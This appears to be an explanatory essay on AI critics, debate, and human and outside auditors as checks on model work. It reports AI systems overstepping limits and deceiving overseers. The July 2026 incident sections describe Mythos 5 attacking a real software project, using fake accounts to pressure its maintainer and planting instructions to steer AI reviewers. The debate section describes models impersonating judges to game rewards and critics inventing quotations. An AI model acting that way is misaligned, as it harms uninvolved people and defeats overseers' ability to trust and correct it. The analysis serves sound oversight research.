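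Written criticism also allows outcomes that a multiple-choice test can't record. A critic that would have assumed UTC too may still ask whether all the invoice timestamps use it, and so expose an error it shares. In another of Zietsman's experiments, by contrast, a function estimated interest rates between two known points with a method that bond markets don't use. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted and then declared the method correct.

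## What separate critic models find

The most direct way to compare critics is to give them the same work and count the errors each one finds. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten Python programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then plant five errors in each during separate sessions. Over 900 sessions, Claude reviewed this work under several arrangements, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

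### Fresh sessions and outside models

Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R). A critic with a precision of 75% and a recall of 60% has an F1 of 67%. A critic that never raises a false alarm but finds only 10% of the errors has an F1 of 18%, because a high score on one measure can't make up for a very low score on the other.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
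|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, fresh context | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4, work and original request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

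The figures are averages over sessions, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. GPT-5.4 found more errors than a fresh session of Claude, but the difference in F1 could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing the work in the conversation that produced it, and its F1 fell to 24.0% when it was also given the original request.

Pairing the two stronger reviewers, a fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4, helped more. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be chance. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten the two Claude sessions mostly because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer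 than Claude, and less because it is a different model.

Claude's review can substitute for GPT-5.4's only if it finds the same errors. It found 35 (55%) of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 found. Judging by the average overlap between GPT-5.4 sessions, a second GPT-5.4 session would have found about three quarters of them. Moving Claude's review to a fresh context hardly changed which errors it found. Its fresh and same-conversation reviews overlapped about as much as two reviews of the same type.

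The experiment can't separate a reviewer's ability from its independence, because GPT-5.4 is a newer and probably stronger model than the two from Google. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and a comment that named the right line but misdescribed the fault could count as a match. The program also compared keywords with error descriptions in Korean, while 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Song has no raw output for Claude's reviews, only records written by a supervising session. Song also discarded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

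Song's earlier paper *Cross-Context Review* had found that a review in a fresh context did better than a second review in the same conversation, and this audit of the same data found that too. The second review was also less precise than a single one, so asking again seems to have produced more false alarms. The paper's first version had also found a fresh context better than a single same-conversation review, but that advantage was no longer significant once Song averaged all the runs and dropped the doubtful one.

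Khullar and colleagues found a much larger benefit when GPT-5 rated its patches in a fresh context. The difference may come from the request, since a model asked for a rating can be lenient by giving a high score, but one asked to list faults has to produce some.

### Errors the author made itself

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested critics on errors that nobody had planted. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote short Python functions. Dong kept 110 that passed the tests Haiku could see but failed a larger hidden set, and 150 that passed both. Auditor models then read each function several times without seeing the hidden tests. Under the main rule, a function counted as flagged if an auditor called for blocking it on any reading.

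| Auditor and rule | Readings | Failing programs flagged | Passing programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, calls to block | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, calls to block | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, calls to block | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, any complaint | 8 | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any complaint | 8 | 59.1% | 34.0% |

OpenAI's Terra looks far better than Sonnet, a stronger model from the author's own company, when the measure is calls to block. The order reverses if every complaint counts, because Sonnet complained about most of the failing programs but rarely called the problem serious. By that count, both models flagged failing programs 1.7 to 1.8 times as often as passing ones, so neither was clearly better at telling them apart. Dong's system also ran Sonnet at a setting that makes repeated readings nearly identical, which gave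 Terra more real chances to find a problem. The gap in calls to block was 10 percentage points after one reading, compared with 26 after repeated readings.

The instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. When Dong told Terra to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, the share of failing programs it flagged rose by 31 percentage points, and the share of passing programs it flagged rose by 21.

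In 20 readings between them, three of the auditors never flagged 57 of the 110 failing programs. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these 57, the written task didn't determine what the hidden tests expected. If the raters are right, using a different model as the critic would not have helped much, because the critic needed to know what the customer wanted.

Haiku was a poor critic of its own work. On steps of research calculations, it flagged 26% of the failing steps it had written and 18% of the passing ones, so its objections did little to distinguish the two. Terra flagged 73% of the failing steps and 36% of the passing ones. Much of Haiku's trouble was probably that it is a weak critic in general, rather than that it shared the errors it was checking for, because it also did badly on work it hadn't written. Given 140 clean tables of scientific data, it objected to 67, and in at least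 48 cases it said something false about the file. Terra objected to four of the clean tables and caught 65 of 140 tables with planted faults.

An open problem in mathematics has no hidden tests to settle a disagreement between critics. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, built a system to search for a proof about error-correcting codes and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 check each attempt presented as successful. Of 12 such attempts, Gemini approved three as solutions to the problem, and a system with Gemini as its only critic would have reported them as such, but GPT-5.4 rejected all three. Gemini had written ten of the 12, so at least one of its approvals was for its own proof.

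No expert has judged those three attempts, though the researchers still describe the problem as open. They also did not test whether a second Gemini session would have rejected the attempts too. Each added critic also creates another way for the system to fail. Claude returned no usable verdict on ten of the 12 attempts. Because the system required all three approvals and recorded a missing verdict as a rejection, it would have rejected even a correct proof on those ten occasions, and nothing alerted the operators.

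### Critics trained for the job

Most of these critics were general-purpose models following a prompt. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models specifically to criticize model-written code. Their critics caught more bugs than unaided people did, but also invented some. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, so the people seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

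A trained critic can improve the work of a larger model. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small critics monitored larger coding agents, pointed out errors, suggested changes in strategy and warned when an agent was using up its budget. They raised the rate at which six agents fixed real software bugs by 5.6% to 16.0%. However, the researchers built the critics' training data with Claude Opus 4.6, so the improvement partly reflects a much stronger model's judgment.

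Developers can also train the model that writes the code to critique code, which can improve its writing. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewarded a model both for writing working code and for correctly judging whether code worked. The model scored 59.0 on a programming benchmark, 2.4 points higher than a version trained only to write code. A version trained only to judge code did worse than the one trained only to write it.

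### Debate before a judge

Training can also give two copies of a model opposing goals. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, so a judge who couldn't have answered the question can still tell who has the better case. Debate has the best claim to being real opposition of all the ways a model might oppose itself, because one copy gains only if the other loses, but both copies still have the same knowledge.

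*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave the first evidence that training models to debate helps judges. In its reading test, the judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted, so it was unclear whether debate would help a judge who could see the whole text.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that harder case at Google DeepMind with math problems. One Gemini model acted as author, solving a problem, and then as critic, writing a short critique of the solution. A weaker Gemini model, kept fixed during training, read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six votes favored the author, the author's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Training then adjusted the shared weights to improve the model's performance in both roles. The researchers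 used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the extra two points, since a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

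In preliminary tests, critics that didn't learn alongside the author worked no better than no critic at all. This is some of the best evidence that a copy of the author with opposing interests can do something an ordinary outside critic can't, because the copy adapts as the author finds new tricks.

However, the copy did not become a fair critic. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only when the author lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the author's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the author reply partly fixed this. Because a critic trained this way objects to most solutions, right or wrong, the judge learns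 something only by checking the critic's reasons.

### Who can judge a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known areas of science and technology. People chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Weighted voting among several people did better, reaching 65.3%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single copy instead argued for one statement and answered questions.

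Debate had mixed results for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. One plausible reason is that both models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters could teach them less and had more correct answers to argue them out of.

A debater can learn to exploit weaknesses in people's judgment. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which one debater did this. Two of the eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater, compared with 119 of the other 188 (63%).

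*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a critic that could agree or disagree with the model whose answer it reviewed. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. In those three, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its points. One critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

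The judge may depend too much on the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the project by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that one judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly accepting what the critic said without checking it. The judge and critic always came from the same model family, so they may also have made the same mistakes.

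### When both sides hold the same false belief

Opposing interests give a critic a reason to look for faults but don't help it recognize them. If two copies of the coding agent debated the invoice patch, the critic might attack the time-zone assumption and a dozen others just to win, and a judge who couldn't open the old records couldn't tell which objection was valid. Cooperation makes this worse. *M3MAD-Bench* traced 65 of 100 failed group discussions to agents reinforcing each other's mistaken assumptions. But removing the pressure to agree doesn't correct a mistaken assumption.

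Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied a shared belief under controlled conditions, though without a debate. They trained a small Qwen model to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote its own programming tasks, solved them, and trained on the solutions that matched an answer key. When the key came from running the model's own programs, every key the researchers audited contained the misreading, and after three rounds the model still solved no more than 3% of the problems where the misreading mattered. When the key came from programs by the original model, which didn't have the planted belief, that share rose to between 23% and 58%.

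The computer ran the programs correctly in both versions, but the false belief was about what the programs should do. The successful critic had the same architecture as the author and almost all the same training. It differed on the one point that mattered, and overall measures of similarity between models could easily miss that difference.

Chauhan and colleagues had also taught the model to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, a belief it held almost without exception. Even with a correct answer key, six rounds of training in one run barely changed this belief. The method trained only on tasks that the model solved in at least one of eight tries, and the model almost never solved tasks that used this phrase, so there was nothing to reinforce. Debate training might have the same problem, because it can't reward an objection that the critic never makes.

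### Strength against difference

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between two critics, a strong copy of the model that wrote the work and a weaker, unrelated model. Suppose the work contains 100 errors, 50 of which come from beliefs that the copy shares and so can't detect. The copy catches 80% of the other 50 in each review. The unrelated model shares only 20 of the errors, 10 from each group, but catches just 40% of the other 80 in each review.

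| Reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Stranger once | 32 |
| Copy once | 40 |
| Copy twice | 48 |
| Copy once, then stranger once | 59 |

The copy is the better choice for a single review, but a different model is better for the second. If the copy shared 60 of the errors instead of 50, one review by either would find 32. Song's results roughly match this pattern. Single reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4 differed little, but using one of each was clearly better than using Claude twice. The example ignores false alarms, though, and a weak reviewer of a different model may raise many.

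How the developer combines the critics also matters. *SLMJury* (2026) had models judge whether answers were correct. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, and used three times the computation. The top judges made mostly the same mistakes. But these panels decided by majority vote, which discards a correct objection if only one member raises it. A developer can keep such objections by collecting them from every critic, but then someone or something has to check them all.

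The better choice of reviewer may also depend on the kind of work. On Song's programs, a fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, every outside reviewer, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 30.1%, while no Claude arrangement scored above 24.5%. The language mismatch can't fully explain this gap, because Claude's same-conversation reviews were mostly in Korean and did no better. Song used only ten tutorials, all with planted errors, and didn't test the difference statistically. Still, this is the clearest case of weaker outside models reviewing work better than a copy of the strong model that wrote it.

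Separate critic models also have gaps in their knowledge. By a rough automatic count, about 9% of their false alarms reflected the critic's own training more than any defect in the work, and in most of these the critic claimed that some tool or feature didn't exist. A critic older than the model it reviews may well make this mistake often, since the newer model can know about tools released after the critic's training ended.

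Developers usually don't know how many of the author model's errors a copy of that model would miss. They can estimate this by collecting mistakes that tests or customers have exposed and giving the faulty work to both the copy and the separate critic in fresh contexts. The estimate will probably be too low because the sample leaves out errors that nobody has noticed yet.

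## Human reviewers and outside auditors

A developer can test a critic on past mistakes only after someone has found them, often a customer or an engineer who had no part in the work. Such people may have information that no model has. They may also gain nothing from a quick approval, have to answer for what they approve, and be able to stop the work. But being human or working for another organization doesn't guarantee these advantages, and experiments on auditors show how easily they are lost.

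### What another model may lack

Some things that would fool several critic models at once have no effect on a person. In July 2026, during security tests in Britain, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic examined the worst run and eight others. In five of the other eight, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to include instructions to steer the reviewer. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read, whereas a human reviewer would probably find them suspicious. People have other weaknesses, and in the worst run Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a human developer.

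People can also face consequences for approving bad work. An engineer who approves the faulty invoice patch may have to explain it to angry customers, and an accountant who signs false accounts can lose a license. A company can replace a model that approves faulty patches, but the model has no salary or license to lose, so responsibility stays with whoever decided to rely on it. Holding a reviewer accountable still requires tracing the failure to the approval, which is difficult if nobody recorded who reviewed what.

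### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors measure pollution from industrial plants and report it to the regulator. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

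For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was fixed in advance and covered the cost of taking measurements. Independent technicians also revisited a random sample of the plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports. The other plants kept the old system.

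Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

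The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some auditors may have become more accurate simply because they could now afford to take proper measurements. The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator's power to punish plants for what the auditors reported.

### Auditors who mean to be honest

The Gujarat auditors had an obvious reason to lie. Other experiments suggest that a client can bias even auditors who are trying to be accurate. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe one in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). Participants read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale, and some played the seller's auditor while others played the buyer's. The researchers then asked participants for their private estimates of the company's true value, and paid them more the closer they came to the judgment of impartial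 experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did.

The researchers found the same bias in professionals. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five ambiguous cases and asked half to imagine that the company under audit had hired them. The rest imagined that they worked for another company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to decide that the accounts followed the rules. The client was imaginary, so fear of losing its business can't explain the difference.

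Both experiments used questions without a clear answer, which leave more room for bias than questions of arithmetic do. But reviewers face many such questions, including whether a missing test matters or a risk is acceptable. Removing the client relationship might have reduced these auditors' bias, but penalties for deliberate lying would not have, because the auditors apparently believed their own estimates.

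### A critic chosen by the developer

A company that uses a critic model to review its coding agent chooses the critic, writes its prompt and pays for its use, much as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The critic doesn't need the company's business, so the threat of losing a contract can't influence it. But the company can still end up with a lenient critic, even if no critic has any interest in the result, because it can replace any that object too often. Suppose it tries three critics, which object to 5%, 15% and 30% of its patches. If it is behind schedule, it may choose the first, though the rate of objections alone doesn't show whether that critic is the most precise or the least observant.

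A prompt can also create a kind of client relationship. The professional auditors changed their judgments after only imagining who had hired them, and a developer can just as easily assign a model a role, for instance by telling it to help the team ship its product. It is an open question whether models respond to such roles as the auditors did. A developer could test this by giving one model the same patches under two prompts, one from the team that wrote the code and one from a customer that depends on it.

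Random assignment would prevent a company from picking the most lenient critic, if someone else chooses the pool of critics. It would also make it harder to train the coding agent to please a particular critic. Central payment matters less for a model, but it would matter for a firm that sells AI audits, which can lose customers by being strict.

The repeat measurements in Gujarat are the easiest part to copy. Suppose a critic has approved 2,000 changes. An independent engineer carefully examines 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds errors in 6. The critic has probably approved about 120 faulty changes, although the number could be anywhere from about 55 to 250. This check would be a far better guide to the critic's performance than the critic's own confidence, and would take 5% of the effort of checking everything. It works only if the engineer can recognize the errors, and if the author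 and critic can't predict which changes the engineer will check.

### What human and AI reviewers notice

The best measurements of how much human and AI criticisms overlap come from scientific peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature family journals. They counted two criticisms as the same only if both made the same point about the same part of a paper.

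| Reviewers compared | Share of criticisms that matched |
|---|---|
| Two people | 3.4% |
| A person and an AI | 5.1% |
| Two AIs | 20.9% |

Two human reviewers overlapped even less than a human and an AI did, so the low overlap between people and AI doesn't mean that they think in especially different ways. A paper has many possible faults, and each reviewer mentions only a few. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI therefore left the panel about as varied as before. Replacing all of them made it less varied, because the AI reviewers repeated one another. A panel of three AIs covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticized, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms.

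The experts judged 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised to be correct. This is a strong reason to add an AI reviewer to a human panel, but the 46.3% is an equally strong reason not to use only AIs. The experiment measured which criticisms reviewers made, but not what share of a paper's real errors they found, since nobody knows the total number of errors in a published paper.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI review to the human reviews of papers submitted to its 2026 conference, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports what authors and reviewers thought of it. The AI reviews were useful according to 53.9% of respondents, but 49.4% agreed that these reviews had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed. Authors were divided on whether the AI had raised important points that the human reviewers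 had left out, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing. These are opinions, and authors have their own reasons to like or dislike a review.

### Volume and time

Human review takes longer when there is more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled. If an engineer who used to spend ten hours a week reviewing 20 changes now has 40, each change gets 15 minutes instead of 30, unless the engineer reviews for longer or approves some changes without reading them.

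The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality held up. But a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so this measure misses unnoticed errors. If the share stays the same while output doubles, the number of reversed changes also doubles, and someone has to deal with them.

Some records are too large for people to review. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A person spending one minute on each would need more than 70 working years to read them. People could read only what an AI had selected, so any mistake in the selection would limit what they could find.

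### Deference and difficult work

Reviewers who have time to read AI output may still trust it too readily. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with ChatGPT suggestions they were free to ignore. The doctors averaged about 85% when the suggestions were unaltered and about 73% when the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI, but it had not fully protected them from these errors.

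Good writing can also mislead reviewers. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, which was reasonable when good prose took a lot of effort. A language model can now write a weak argument as fluently as a strong one. Kostakos proposes that peer reviewers largely ignore the writing. The paper offers no experimental evidence for this proposal, which would be hard to follow because reviewers learn about a method by reading its description. Still, anyone who checks a model's work should ask for data, tests or proofs that they can examine separately from the explanation.

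A careful reviewer can also lack the skill to find an error. Human graders passed mathematical proofs in which AI critics later found serious errors, and people judging little-known areas of science did no better than guessing until they read a debate. A company that asks a generalist to approve specialist work has someone to hold responsible but may catch few extra errors.

### Reading the self-critique first

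Criticism written by an AI can help people find errors they would miss alone, as it did in OpenAI's experiments with summaries and code. A human reviewer has to decide when to read that criticism.

A model's self-critique lists the faults the model could detect. A reviewer who reads it first may spend their time checking that list, even though the errors missing from it most need independent review. Suppose a patch has ten errors and the self-critique names four. A reviewer working alone would find five, including two of those four. If the reviewer records these five before reading the self-critique, the combined list has seven errors. If the reviewer reads the self-critique first, confirms its four errors and then finds only one of the other three, the combined list has five.

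This is a prediction from the research on anchoring, and the numbers are invented. In a real trial, the reviewer might learn from the self-critique what to look for and so find more errors. A developer could test this by randomly varying when reviewers see the critique and counting the errors they find that aren't in it.

Asking reviewers whether a critique influenced them would be less reliable. At the 2026 conference, 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, while 55.6% disagreed. Most of them may have judged independently, but reviewers can be influenced without noticing. The auditors who valued the fictional company probably didn't think their role had influenced them.

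### One incident, two assessments

The incident of July 2026 is a rare case in which a model's developer and an outside body both published detailed analyses of the same behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing how well models could attack a simulated computer network. It had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and turned off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

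In the most serious case, Mythos 5 failed to solve its task by permitted means, partly because the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. It then submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press for approval. The project rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) in October, on the same day that Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives Anthropic's main figures.

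| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the incident | Designed and ran the test | Made the model |
| Special access | Full written reasoning of models from two companies | Knowledge of how it trained Mythos 5, and an unreleased model |
| Main experiment | Added facts to the model's notes just before it submitted the code | Replayed the run from different points and edited the model's earlier reasoning |
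| Proposed cause | "Motivated reasoning" that favors finishing the task | "Momentum" once an attack has begun |
| Possible reason newer models did better | They suspected that they were being tested | Better training |

AISI's researchers took the summary Mythos 5 had of its earlier work and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then let the run continue in a simulation with no internet access. With all 16 facts added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25.

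The researchers also asked the model directly about what it was doing. After about four added facts, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when they let it continue from the same summary, it attacked. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said this would harm real people. The gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question, and was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

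A developer who stopped the run and asked the model for a review would often have received the right answer, but the model didn't apply that answer when it went back to work. Its explanations were also biased. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In about a third of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 made the circular argument that the test had to be solvable, so its chosen route must be part of the test.

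Anthropic's results look more hopeful, but only for early interventions. When it replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to note that it might harm real people. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when an edit showed that the developers were real. These results are compatible with AISI's, because AISI stepped in when the model was already about to submit the code. Together they suggest that a critique is much more useful before an agent has settled on a plan. But timing may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's early edit changed the model's own reasoning and not just the facts available to it.

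### What each assessment added

The two disagree most clearly about newer models. In Anthropic's replays, these began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, and Anthropic suggests that better training may be one reason. In a separate AISI evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60% of the time, while its successors Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so 0.3% and 0% of the time. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not credit the improvement to training.

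AISI's caution is better supported, since neither assessment can rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the more favorable explanation, although that doesn't make it wrong. AISI's refusal to draw a conclusion that suited the developer was a bigger contribution than any new facts it found. As an outside body, it could also compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's, and it found the same problem in both. But it couldn't determine what caused the behavior, because it had no information about training, which only Anthropic could supply.

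Anthropic's internal review called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty" and said the company had never seen such manipulation of real people in earlier incidents or internal tests. But AISI had already disclosed the incident in August and had the transcripts, so playing it down would have been difficult. The case therefore doesn't show how frank a company would be if nobody else had the evidence. Anthropic had found and disclosed three other incidents itself in July, but it missed a fourth because its search had left out some transcripts. It discovered the gap while collecting material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

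The two assessments also weren't fully independent. AISI was investigating a test it had designed, and it had acknowledged in August that its own choices helped make the behavior possible. The two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked. AISI used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to run its simulations and classify what the models did, and Opus 5 was one of the models it was comparing. Anthropic also used a Claude model to simulate parts of its replays and relied on AI classifiers it couldn't fully check by hand. If Claude models misread certain behavior in the same way, the two reports could share that mistake. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a third review, which will be more independent if METR checks the classifications by other means.

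### Who can stop the work

People outside both organizations prevented harm in the incident. A developer with no role in the test examined other code that Mythos 5 had uploaded and warned the project that it was malicious. A human maintainer then refused to approve the submission. The refusal worked because the project's software wouldn't accept the submission without the maintainer's consent, and Mythos 5 couldn't overrule the maintainer.

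Mythos 5 kept trying after the refusal. XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer pointed out the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. It was still pressing for approval when it used up its token allowance. A reviewer may have to reject submissions repeatedly, and an agent doesn't tire, so someone also needs the power to shut down an agent that keeps resubmitting rejected work.

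Outside bodies have much less power over the companies they examine. Järviniemi and colleagues could only make recommendations, and Mythos 5 had been in use since June. AISI had authority over its own tests, and has committed to run tests of this kind without internet access until it has stronger controls.

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's other incidents gives METR wide access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information. But it initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic has to agree to any extension. By contrast, the plants in Gujarat's new system could not choose their auditor or decide when the audit would end.
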